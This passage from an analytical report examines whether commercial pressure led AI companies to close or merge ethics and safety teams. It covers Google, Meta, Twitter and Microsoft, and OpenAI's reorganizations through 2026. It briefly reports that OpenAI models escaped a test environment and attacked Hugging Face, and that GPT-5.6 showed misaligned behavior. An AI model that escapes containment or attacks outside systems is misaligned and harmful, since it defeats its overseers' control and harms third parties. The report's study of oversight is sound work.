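As with headcounts, a constant bias would matter less. But competition is likely to make labs more secretive in the same years that revenue and funding grow fastest, so the bias changes along with the boom. If labs mostly hide capability research, secrecy raises the safety share of what they publish. A rising share is then weak evidence that safety effort has kept up, while a falling share is better evidence that it hasn't. Anthropic's decline would therefore be the most informative of Finke's three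 results, if it held after adding the alignment site.

Secrecy may also change how much safety research a company does. The data company Zeki told Fortune (2026) that Google DeepMind had been losing more staff to rivals as its publication rules tightened, and that the rules may have made the lab less attractive to people who care about research. Over 12 months, a quarter of those who left went to Anthropic. Safety researchers who leave to publish would take their work to another lab, and a count of papers would show less safety research at one company and more at the other.

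The number of safety publications is more useful than their share, because it stays the same when a lab hides capability research. If a lab's safety papers doubled in two years, under the same publication rules and without a drop in quality, its safety research probably grew. One could then compare that growth with the company's. As Stein-Perlman notes, counting papers misses how good they are, so someone would have to read them to check their quality.

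## Corporate AI ethics teams, 2014 to 2023

Strauss and colleagues found that companies had left research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. By then, Meta, Twitter and Microsoft had also closed four internal teams that dealt with such questions, all between September 2022 and November 2023. The technology industry was in a slump for part of that period and rushing into generative AI for most of it, and either could have caused the closures.

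### How the ethics bodies began

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $500 million and agreed to set up an ethics board as part of the deal. The Guardian asked both companies about the board several times over the next three years. It got one answer on the record, in January 2016, when DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the board had met but was internal and discussed confidential matters. DeepMind wouldn't say who sat on it.

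DeepMind's managers later negotiated for more independence, perhaps through a legal structure like those non-profits use. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal story, reports that such structures made no financial sense for Google, which was still paying for a unit that earned no profit. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Outsiders can't tell whether a board like this ever changes a decision, so its existence is poor evidence of safety effort.

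DeepMind Ethics & Society opened in October 2017 with eight people and planned to triple in size within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). Its leaders, Legassick and Harding (2017), wrote in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* that the unit was meant to give engineers practical help with ethical questions and to do research that would let the public foresee AI's effects and have a say in them. At Google itself, Margaret Mitchell founded the Ethical AI team around the same time, and Timnit Gebru joined her as co-leader in 2018.

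Facebook (now Meta) set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to look for possible harms in new products. In 2022 the team had about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. Also in 2018, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, an architect of Facebook's recommendation algorithm, took charge of a separate Responsible AI division, according to *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*. Its job was to make the algorithm less prone to spreading disinformation and hate speech.

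Microsoft opened an Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules. A separate Ethics and Society team helped designers apply such rules. It was largest in 2020, with about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. At Twitter, Rumman Chowdhury led a small machine-learning ethics team, whose work included correcting a photo-cropping program that seemed to favor white faces.

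Scandals explain when these teams were founded at least as well as growth does, though most date from years when their companies were growing fast. DeepMind's unit followed criticism of how the company had used patients' health data. Facebook set up Responsible Innovation in the year the public learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of its users. Instagram, which Facebook owned, formed an "equity" team in 2020 after a police officer murdered George Floyd. Companies could probably afford such teams because they were growing, but started them when they did because of public anger. A company that hires ethicists in response to bad press also has less reason to keep them once the coverage stops.

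### The dispute at Google

The best-known conflict over corporate AI ethics came before the downturn and the generative AI boom. By late 2020, Gebru, Mitchell and several co-authors inside and outside Google had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots. It warned that training these models uses a lot of energy, that they pick up prejudices from huge amounts of web text, and that they produce fluent language without understanding it. Managers told the Google authors to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper and what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them.

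According to Google, Gebru resigned and the company accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, then the head of its AI research, told staff in an email that the authors had given reviewers one day instead of the required two weeks, and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru says Google fired her. By her account, she expected to discuss a departure date after her vacation, but the company ended her employment immediately, citing an email in which she had criticized its diversity efforts to colleagues.

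Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

Later summaries tend to pick one cause for Gebru's firing. Platformer connects it with the paper, whereas *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (Bove, 2023) connects it with her criticism of Google on diversity and adds that the company disputed this. The two causes are compatible, and neither is a shortage of money. Alphabet's revenue grew by 13% in 2020. In May 2021, a few months after Google lost its two most prominent ethics researchers, its head of responsible AI, Marian Croak, said at a Wall Street Journal event that her group would double to 200 researchers.

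The dispute was about whether employees could publish findings that reflected badly on a technology Google was developing, so a headcount would not have measured it. Commercial interest may well have affected how strictly Google reviewed the paper, since it already used language models in its search engine. But if this made Google's ethics research less useful, it happened without a budget cut and two years before ChatGPT was released.

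### Meta and Twitter in the slump

Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022. *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products* (Taylor, 2022) described the closure as part of a wider effort to save money. In July, Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said that teams would shrink. Meta's shares had lost more than half their value since January.

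Meta gave a different reason. It said it still believed in the team's goals but preferred to have teams for specific issues, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Meta disbands Responsible Innovation team*. It expected to reassign most of the staff but did not guarantee everyone a job. Six months later it told Bove that most of them were still at the company, working directly with product teams.

Meta could easily have afforded to keep the team. At an assumed $500,000 per person, two dozen people would cost $12 million a year, or about a tenth of one percent of the $10 billion Meta was investing in the metaverse, its project for virtual worlds. The slump may have led managers to look for teams to cut, but they still chose this one. Generative AI probably wasn't the reason, since ChatGPT came out nearly three months later and Meta didn't form its generative AI team until the following February.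 If another project displaced the ethics team, it was more likely the metaverse.

Twitter was in much worse financial shape. Elon Musk bought it in October 2022 and within three weeks had dismissed half of its 7,500 full-time employees (Fortune, 2022). The cuts eliminated the whole machine-learning ethics team, and no one clearly took over its work. Musk wrote that there was no choice when the company was losing more than $4 million a day, according to The Quint. That comes to about $1.5 billion a year. By March 2023, three quarters of the workforce had gone, according to the news site Prasashan.

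The ethics team appears to have been cut to save money, but Musk may have wanted it gone regardless of the company's finances. Bove, citing a report in Wired, writes that its members knew Musk intended to eliminate the team and hurried to publish months of research before he took over. A rush to build AI products is a less likely explanation. Musk was reportedly recruiting people to build a rival to ChatGPT by March 2023, but the team was cut before ChatGPT came out.

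### Pressure to ship at Microsoft

Microsoft had money but was in a hurry to release new AI models when its managers reorganized the Ethics and Society team in October 2022, leaving it with about seven people. Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the decision to the team. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to get OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after those, into customers' hands "at a very high speed". Because of that pressure, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of the organization.

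One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, citing the harm the company had done to society. He said he probably wouldn't, "'cause unfortunately the pressures remain the same." He also said that the team wasn't going away but "evolving", with more of the work happening inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, the remaining members learned on a call that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

Little other evidence connects an ethics team's losses so directly to the rush to sell AI. Montgomery was speaking to the people affected rather than to the press, and the explanation didn't flatter the company. The remarks came before ChatGPT's release, so Microsoft, as OpenAI's partner, was feeling this pressure before most of the industry.

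The recording is limited evidence. Montgomery was passing on what his superiors wanted, and a manager delivering bad news has some reason to blame people who are absent. His published remarks don't include an order from Scott or Nadella to shrink the ethics team. In Bove's retelling, executives also told the team that calls to slow down for ethical reasons weren't appreciated, but Platformer quotes nothing so explicit. Montgomery was also speaking in October, about the transfers, before the team's last seven members lost their jobs in March as part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

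Microsoft had a clear financial reason to hurry. When it relaunched Bing with AI, it told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. A four-week delay would therefore cost about $150 million for each point it expected to gain, far more than 30 salaries. The cost of delay also raises injury rates in mining booms.

In 2022, Ethics and Society also wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, an upcoming Microsoft product that used an OpenAI model to make pictures from written descriptions. Testers had found that an artist's name and a medium were enough to produce images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own work. The team proposed that Microsoft block the names of living artists and create a marketplace for selling their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither and launched the tool in a few countries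 that October. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns. Both accounts could be true if Microsoft made smaller changes than the team had asked for.

Microsoft publicly explained the closure of its Ethics and Society team in terms of organization rather than speed. In *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023), the company said it had invested in the team behind its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, and had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of Ethics and Society, which affected seven people. Microsoft argued that a single team was never going to be enough to get the whole company to follow its principles.

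According to the same post, nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI at Microsoft in May 2023, 129 of them full time. A year later the company reported that the total had risen to 400 during 2023 and that more than half were full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). So the full-time staff grew by at least 55%, even though the company had closed its best-known ethics team. However, some of the 50 additional people already worked at Microsoft, and the company decides what counts as responsible AI.

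The advocacy group Center for AI Policy took a less favorable view in *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024). It assumed that the 400 people did the work of 300 full-time staff, compared that with an outside estimate of 7,133 AI employees in March 2023, and concluded that responsible AI staff made up at most 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. Like Olson's 3.4%, this figure is for a single date, so it can't show how the boom affected the share.

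### The end of Meta's Responsible AI team

Meta's other ethics team, Responsible AI, lasted longer. Quiñonero Candela left in 2021, and in 2022 Meta spread the team's staff among its product groups. It broke up the team in November 2023. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that most members would join the generative AI group Meta had formed that February. Reuters attributed the change to Meta moving more resources into generative AI. The company had just begun giving advertisers tools that write text and create image backgrounds.

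By then Meta's slump was over. It had reported third-quarter revenue 23% higher than a year before, so a shortage of money is a poor explanation. It had also finished its big layoffs, which removed 25% of its staff over 2022 and 2023, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

Of the four closures, Meta's most resembles crowding out, because the company's revenue was growing when it moved people from preventing harm to the group building the product. It is less clear what they did there. A bias specialist who joined the generative AI group might have tested its chatbot for racist answers, or might soon have been tuning advertising tools instead. If most of them did work like the chatbot testing, Meta lost an independent team but not much safety effort.

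### Comparing the cuts with company layoffs

All four teams ended with no staff, so each shrank by more than its company did.

| Team and date of closure | Size before | Cuts across the company | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | about 24 | none yet, then 13% in November | most moved to other jobs |
| Twitter machine-learning ethics, November 2022 | small | about 50% | all lost their jobs |
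| Microsoft Ethics and Society, March 2023 | about 30 in 2020, 7 after October 2022 | under 5% | most moved, 7 lost their jobs |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | not known | 25% over 2022 and 2023 | most moved to generative AI |

That comparison is unfair, however, because companies often cut whole teams at a time. If Twitter had chosen half its employees at random, a team of ten would have had about one chance in a thousand of losing everyone. But Twitter also closed its human rights team. VentureBeat reported that Meta's layoffs of 11,000 people in November 2022 included all 50 members of a group called Probability, which worked on machine-learning infrastructure and chip design rather than ethics. Large layoffs will eliminate some teams completely, and a few of those will be ethics teams.

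A better test is whether ethics staff were more likely to lose their jobs than other employees, which can be roughly estimated for Microsoft. The company had 221,000 employees in June 2022, according to PBS, so it cut about 4.5% of its workforce when it eliminated 10,000 jobs. The seven ethics job cuts equal 23% of the 30 people who belonged to Ethics and Society in 2020, five times the company's rate. They equal about 5% of all full-time responsible AI staff (7 out of 136, adding them back to the 129), roughly the company's rate. If part-time staff are included, the figure is 2%, less than half the company's rate. Other responsible AI staff may have lost their jobs in the same layoffs, so the last two figures could be too low.

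The three percentages come from the same seven people. The claim that Microsoft singled out its ethicists depends on Ethics and Society having done work that the rest of the 350 didn't. That is quite plausible, because a former member told Platformer that product staff often couldn't see how the central office's principles applied to them, and that the team's job was to show them. But a headcount can't settle the question, because it doesn't measure the kind of work that Microsoft lost.

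Nobody can make even this rough estimate for Google. In March 2023 the Financial Times, citing one person close to the company, reported that some ethics staff were among the more than 12,000 people Google had laid off. The article appears in Creatori di Futuro's *Big tech companies cut AI ethics staff, raising safety concerns*. Google wouldn't say how many ethics staff it had laid off, and told Bove that the newspaper's claims were inaccurate. The article reported that dozens of ethics staff were affected across all the companies it covered, out of tens of thousands of technology workers who had lost their jobs. Ethics staff were such a small part of the industry that these figures don't show whether they fared much worse than average or no worse.

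### Downturn or product rush

What happened to the staff is more informative than their number. A company that needs cash has to lay people off, as Twitter did. Moving an ethicist to a product team saves no salary, although it may save the cost of hiring someone else. A shortage of cash therefore explains the closure of Twitter's team fairly well, but it explains Microsoft's transfers in October 2022 badly and the end of Meta's Responsible AI team hardly at all.

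The product rush better explains the last two cases. A manager gave it as the reason for the first, and the second moved people directly into the group with the new products. Microsoft's seven layoffs in March 2023 probably needed both causes. The rush had already left the team very small, which made it easy to cut when the company wanted to reduce jobs. Neither explanation fits Meta's Responsible Innovation team well, because the company could afford it and wasn't yet rushing to sell generative AI.

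Andrew Strait, who once worked on ethics and policy at DeepMind, told the Financial Times that companies were neglecting responsible AI for the sake of competition. There is good evidence that Microsoft did this, but much less evidence for the industry as a whole, partly because the downturn gave every company an acceptable reason to close a team it might have wanted to close anyway.

The companies' argument that ethics staff do more good inside product teams also deserves some weight. Microsoft copied the arrangement from its work on privacy, security and accessibility. A central team can write a memo about Bing Image Creator and still see the product launch without its main proposals, whereas someone on the product team may be able to change the design. In 2022 Meta was also moving its AI researchers in general, not only its ethicists, closer to its products.

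But someone on a product team may have other duties and reports to a manager who is responsible for the launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts that people in this situation will favor measurable work. Suppose that 23 of Microsoft's 30 ethicists moved and 7 lost their jobs. If the 23 still spent all their time on ethics, the company lost 23% of the team's effort. If they spent half their time on it, the company lost 62%. To make up for the larger loss, each remaining hour would have to do about 2.6 times as much good as before.

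## Safety teams created and dissolved since 2023

Since 2023, OpenAI has had at least four teams working on the dangers of very capable AI. It has dissolved three of them, and it denies a report that it dissolved the fourth. OpenAI has mostly moved its safety staff to other teams, just as Microsoft and Meta mostly moved staff into product groups when they closed ethics teams. A list of closures is therefore a poor measure of how much safety work stopped.

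| Team | Dates | Size at the end | What happened to the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 to May 2024 | about 25 | both leaders left, remaining members joined wider research groups |
| AGI Readiness | ended October 2024 | not known | its leader left, other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 to early 2026 | 7 | all moved to other jobs at OpenAI |
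| Preparedness | began late 2023, status disputed since July 2026 | not known | its head changed jobs, no known layoffs |

### From Superalignment to Mission Alignment

Superalignment's launch added less safety effort than it seemed to. Leike said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined it, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). The launch mainly gave existing researchers a new name, a co-founder as leader and a promise of compute that OpenAI largely didn't keep. The team's closure also removed less safety effort than it seemed to, because OpenAI moved the remaining members into its broader research efforts, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). Counting 25 safety researchers gained in 2023 and 25 lost in 2024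 would therefore probably overstate both changes.

Within two weeks of the closure, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to produce recommendations. OpenAI disclosed in the same announcement that it was training its next frontier model, Fortune (2024) reported. The committee was meant to advise on major safety decisions, so it did not replace a research team. It also wasn't very stable. Five of its original members were senior employees, and by April 2025 only two of them still had similar jobs at OpenAI, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Altman had also left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and board member, had become its chair.

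OpenAI's AGI Readiness team studied whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at OpenAI, and the company divided the team among other departments. At least one colleague who had worked closely with Brundage left soon after, partly because the team no longer existed.

On September 25, 2024, Altman announced that Joshua Achiam, a longtime safety researcher, would lead another new OpenAI team, Mission Alignment. In early 2026 the company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

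It is unclear how much safety research ended when OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's stated mission that AGI should benefit all of humanity, which could mostly involve internal culture and communication. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes a company description that is closer to research, about keeping its AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values".

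About a week before the news of the closure, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was moving resources from experimental research to the language models behind ChatGPT, and that senior staff were leaving as a result (carried by the Irish Times as *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, 2026). If that shift also ended Mission Alignment, it crowded out safety research along with other long-term work, even if OpenAI didn't target the team for working on safety. But no public evidence connects the two events except their dates.

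OpenAI's Superalignment and Mission Alignment teams had about 32 people in total when they closed. By the broadest count, OpenAI had around 200 safety staff in March 2026, so its safety staff may well have grown while it was closing its best-known teams.

### The merger with research

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under its research organization. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the teams would report to Mia Glaese, previously head of alignment and a vice president of research, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head under Glaese. Zeff broke the story in Wired and quoted from the memo. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counted this as the second time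 in less than two years that OpenAI had placed safety under a research leader.

In the memo, Chen gave speed as a reason for the reorganization, writing that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had become much shorter, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". Few documents from frontier labs connect rapid growth with a safety reorganization so directly. The closest parallel is Montgomery's recorded remarks at Microsoft.

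However, Montgomery was taking most of an ethics team away. Chen wrote that the demands on safety were increasing, and told Wired that safety work should have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. The memo is therefore good evidence that faster releases led to the merger, but it provides no evidence that the merger reduced safety effort. If anything, Chen described a boom that increased the need for safety work. OpenAI had also launched GPT-5.6 that week and said it showed concerning misaligned behavior compared with earlier models.

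The merger doesn't seem to have gone smoothly. Teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were still going through a messy reorganization in August, according to a Wired report cited in Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Researchers probably get less done during such a reorganization, even if the eventual arrangement is better.

### The dispute over Preparedness

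Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, left in July 2023. OpenAI stopped looking for a successor and replaced the division with three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The Preparedness team dates from late 2023.

Palazzolo reports in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, set up OpenAI's Preparedness team to test models for catastrophic risks before the public could use them. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, OpenAI also made the team responsible for running safety drills, collecting other teams' proposals for reducing risks, and helping to arrange outside audits.

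In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry from leading the Preparedness team to research on AI reasoning, and replaced him with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run Responsible AI at Facebook. Candela stepped down in the spring of 2025 and became, in his own words, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI then told Obsolete that several teams shared the preparedness work and that a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group handled all the governance.

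OpenAI's head of preparedness job, which sits within Safety Systems, seems to have stayed empty for most of a year. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was looking for someone to fill it. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the role.

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's duties to senior staff in existing teams. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the change part of a "streamlining process" ahead of its stock market listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Altman had told employees to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Greg Brockman, the company's president,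 gave a different reason, saying the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

OpenAI then told reporters, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story when TNW published this denial.

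The two accounts share most of their facts:

- Scandinaro no longer leads Preparedness, and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself.
- Different people are responsible for different risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.
- The work continues, and nobody appears to have lost a job over the change.

Engadget and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team still exists. Engadget understands that Scandinaro's move was the only change to it, while the Financial Times reports that its members now work within other groups. Choosing between these accounts would require knowing whether the specialists still share a budget and still write a single assessment of each model, but neither fact is public.

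OpenAI's statements in 2025 also make the change look smaller than the headlines did. If several teams already shared preparedness work in April 2025, that division of labor is at least a year older than the reported closure. But OpenAI later advertised for someone to lead the technical side of all that work, so it presumably thought the job was necessary. The most likely loss is therefore a person responsible for all the catastrophic risks and little else, since Jain is responsible for those risks and the rest of safety.

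The loss was harder to absorb because other safety leaders left at the same time. Achiam and Heidecke announced their departures in July, and Sandhini Agarwal, who was running the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left that month.

In early August, OpenAI slowed down its next model because the model's hacking abilities had reached the critical threshold. Under the current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, such a model needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. So the rules worked at least once after Scandinaro left the post. This only modestly supports OpenAI's side, because the company hasn't said who made the decision, and the testing may have begun before July.

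### Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind brought its safety teams together in 2024, while OpenAI was breaking up Superalignment and AGI Readiness. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, the AGI safety team was part of a larger organization, alongside a team making the current Gemini models safer and another studying how to align AI with people who hold different values. By 2026 much of the work on severe risks had spread to other parts of Google, but the AGI safety team still existed and was hiring. Google DeepMind has therefore achieved some of the integration that OpenAI says it wants while keeping its central team. This weakens the argument that integration requires closing such a team, though Google can more easily afford both.

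Anthropic hired Leike in May 2024, the month his team at OpenAI ended, to lead a new safety team, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic hires former OpenAI safety lead to head up new team* (2024). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, joined Anthropic in August but stayed only about half a year. Some of the safety work that OpenAI lost therefore moved to a rival, which is more likely during a boom because rivals have money to hire. As a result, the field lost less safety work from the closures than OpenAI did.

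Anthropic doesn't seem to have closed a well-known safety team, and its safety staff has almost certainly grown. But outsiders know much less about how it has rearranged its teams, and reporters have covered its reorganizations less than OpenAI's.

The number of safety teams a company has closed can't measure its commitment to safety, because a company with few safety staff has few teams to close. xAI had two or three safety people in March 2026, so a count of closures would make it look better than OpenAI, which had far more.

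The teams Meta is known to have closed, Responsible Innovation in 2022 and Responsible AI in 2023, worked on ethics. If that counts as safety work, Meta's record looks much like OpenAI's; otherwise there is little to compare.

### Embedded or separate teams

Brockman and Chen argue that safety researchers are more useful when they work with the people who build the models. A central team that tests a finished model may find a problem too late to fix without delaying the launch, while a researcher who notices it during training may be able to fix it with almost no delay. TNW adds that a central team can become a place where companies file warnings instead of acting on them, and that many security organizations have moved specialists closer to the engineers for this reason.

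The argument is more convincing for some kinds of safety work than for others. A product group has an obvious use for someone who can stop a coding agent from deleting files, but little use for Superalignment's research on how to supervise future AI systems that are smarter than people. That research needs a manager who will protect it for years without getting anything to ship.

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a newsletter article about the July merger, argues that the number of safety leaders who have left OpenAI matters less than the reporting structure they left behind. Safety teams now report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, and Chen is also responsible for producing new models. If a safety researcher wants to stop a launch and Glaese disagrees, the next person to appeal to is Chen, who has a strong interest in launching.

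A related worry is that safety research that lacks its own budget can shrink without anyone deciding to cut it. Inside a larger research group, a manager can move three of ten safety researchers onto a product problem for a month, and then for another month. When a safety team has its own budget, somebody has to approve a cut, and the team can object.

Superalignment's history doesn't fit the critics' argument well, because it was a separate team led by a co-founder and senior managers still turned down its requests for compute. Control over resources probably protects a team better than its position on an organization chart does. But a separate team does make failures easier to see. Because OpenAI had named a team and stated an amount of compute, Kahn could report that the team hadn't received it. If OpenAI had promised only to integrate safety throughout its research, nobody could have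 shown that it had broken the promise.

Glaese led alignment before she took over safety, so the company can say the merger gave an alignment specialist more power over research. Critics can answer that she now has to balance safety against research goals. Which matters more depends largely on what Chen rewards her for, and outsiders don't know that.

Safety researchers could also get independent support from outside the research organization. Under OpenAI's current framework, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders may accept or reject them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which says this oversight covers all of OpenAI, including its business. In December 2025, OpenAI was also planning a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cybersecurity specialists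 (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*).

OpenAI began a more ambitious attempt in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

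These bodies could partly make up for a loss of independence, but they are less able to make up for a loss of budget because they review decisions and don't run two-year experiments.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

Counting how often safety staff delay a launch would not show whether OpenAI or its critics are right about a merger, because both predict fewer delays afterward. OpenAI expects researchers to fix more problems early and have less to object to at the end, while the critics expect them to object less because the person they would have to persuade is also responsible for the launch.

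The two sides predict different findings by outside assessors afterward. If integration works, assessors should find fewer serious problems in finished models. If safety staff have lost their independence, there should be fewer delays, but assessors should find as many problems as before, or more. Assessors would need to repeat some tests each year, because better tests would reveal more problems even if the models hadn't changed. They would also need enough access to find the problems.

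Counting delays would take too long because OpenAI releases too few models. If separate safety teams delayed 20% of launches and merged teams delayed 10%, detecting that difference reliably by the usual statistical standards would take about 200 launches under each arrangement. Records of particular decisions would be more useful, especially how often OpenAI's leaders rejected recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and the reasons they gave.

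Safety's share of research compute could be measured much sooner. If the July merger only changed who works with whom, that share should have stayed about the same, apart from ordinary weekly variation. If it fell within a few months while total research compute kept growing, the critics would have a much better case. OpenAI could publish the figures for June and December 2026, using the same definition of safety research for both.

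It would also help to track what former members of a safety team are working on six months after a merger. Some may be doing the same research on a different team, while others may be making a product faster or cheaper. Companies could publish this without revealing any secrets, and reporters could learn a good deal from papers and professional profiles. A shift toward safety work with commercial uses would be harder to interpret, because both the companies and their critics expect one. The companies would see it as safety research finally being put to use, while the critics would ask who was still studying the dangers of future models.

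### A timing test

If commercial pressure leads companies to dissolve safety teams, they should do so close to big launches, funding rounds and stock market listings. The table pairs each dated change at OpenAI with a nearby event of this kind. AGI Readiness appears only once because its founding date is unclear.

| Change at OpenAI | Nearby commercial event | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment created, July 5, 2023 | GPT-4 released, March 14, 2023 | 16 weeks |
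| Preparedness created, October or December 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo announced, November 6, 2023 | 11 days or about 6 weeks |
| Superalignment dissolved, May 17, 2024 | GPT-4o released, May 13, 2024 | 4 days |
| Mission Alignment created, September 25, 2024 | $6.6 billion funding round, October 2, 2024 | 7 days |
| AGI Readiness dissolved, about October 23, 2024 | the same funding round | 3 weeks |
| Mission Alignment dissolved, by February 11, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex released, February 5, 2026 | probably under a month |
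| Safety merged with research, about July 10, 2026 | GPT-5.6 released the same week | a few days |
| Preparedness reportedly dissolved, end of July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | about 3 weeks |

The date for Preparedness depends on whether one uses OpenAI's announcement of the team in October or the publication of its framework in December.

Six or seven of the eight changes fall within 30 days of a commercial event. These include all five endings, if the merger and the disputed closure both count as endings, and one or two of the three creations. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that OpenAI tends to close safety teams around commercial events.

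But OpenAI nearly always has something to sell. If commercial events happen at random at a rate of λ per year, the chance that an unrelated date falls within w years of at least one of them is

P = 1 − e^(−2wλ)

For a window of 30 days on either side, w is 30/365. The next table shows what coincidence alone would produce at different rates.

| Commercial events per year | Chance that a random date is within 30 days of one | Chance that at least 6 of 8 are | Chance that all 5 endings are |
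|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 12% | 3% |
| 6 | 63% | 37% | 10% |
| 10 | 81% | 81% | 34% |

Counting only funding rounds and the most important models might give about four commercial events a year. Including models like GPT-5.3-Codex, as the list above does, gives six or more. At six a year, there is a 10% chance that all five endings would fall this close to a commercial event by coincidence, so the timing is suggestive at best.

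Even the 10% figure is probably too low, because the calculation treats the endings as independent. The merger and the reported end of Preparedness happened in the same month and look like parts of one reorganization. If they count as a single ending, the chance rises to 15%.

The result also depends on the 30-day window. With a 14-day window, three to five of the eight changes are close to an event, and about three would be expected by chance. The planned listing can't be used as an event in this test, because OpenAI spent much of 2026 preparing for it without a public date, so every change that year was in some sense close to it.

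The teams' endings coincided more closely with leadership changes than with launches. Sutskever and Leike, Brundage, Achiam, Heidecke and Scandinaro all left or changed jobs at about the time their teams closed or merged. Small safety teams may depend so much on one or two people that they rarely outlast them. Or the leaders may have left because they had lost an argument over resources, in which case commercial pressure may have caused both the departures and the closures. However, Preparedness continued after losing Mądry and Candela, and Safety Systems continued after Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left.

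Fast-growing companies also reorganize often. *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (Axios, 2026) reports that in April 2026 OpenAI divided up the responsibilities of Fidji Simo, then its head of AGI deployment, because she was going on medical leave, which had nothing to do with safety. Twelve executives, including the heads of sales and special projects, had left the company by August, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. One of Axios's sources called the summer's departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

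Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about sixteen, but whether OpenAI's safety teams are shorter-lived than its other teams is unclear. Those durations would be short if the company's typical research team lasted three years, but ordinary if it lasted one. Nobody outside the company can make the comparison, because reporters cover the end of a seven-person safety team but would rarely cover the end of a seven-person team that cleaned training data.

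## What departing and current staff say

People who quit AI companies are the main source of information about refused requests, but they complain about shortages of staff, money or compute less often than one might expect.

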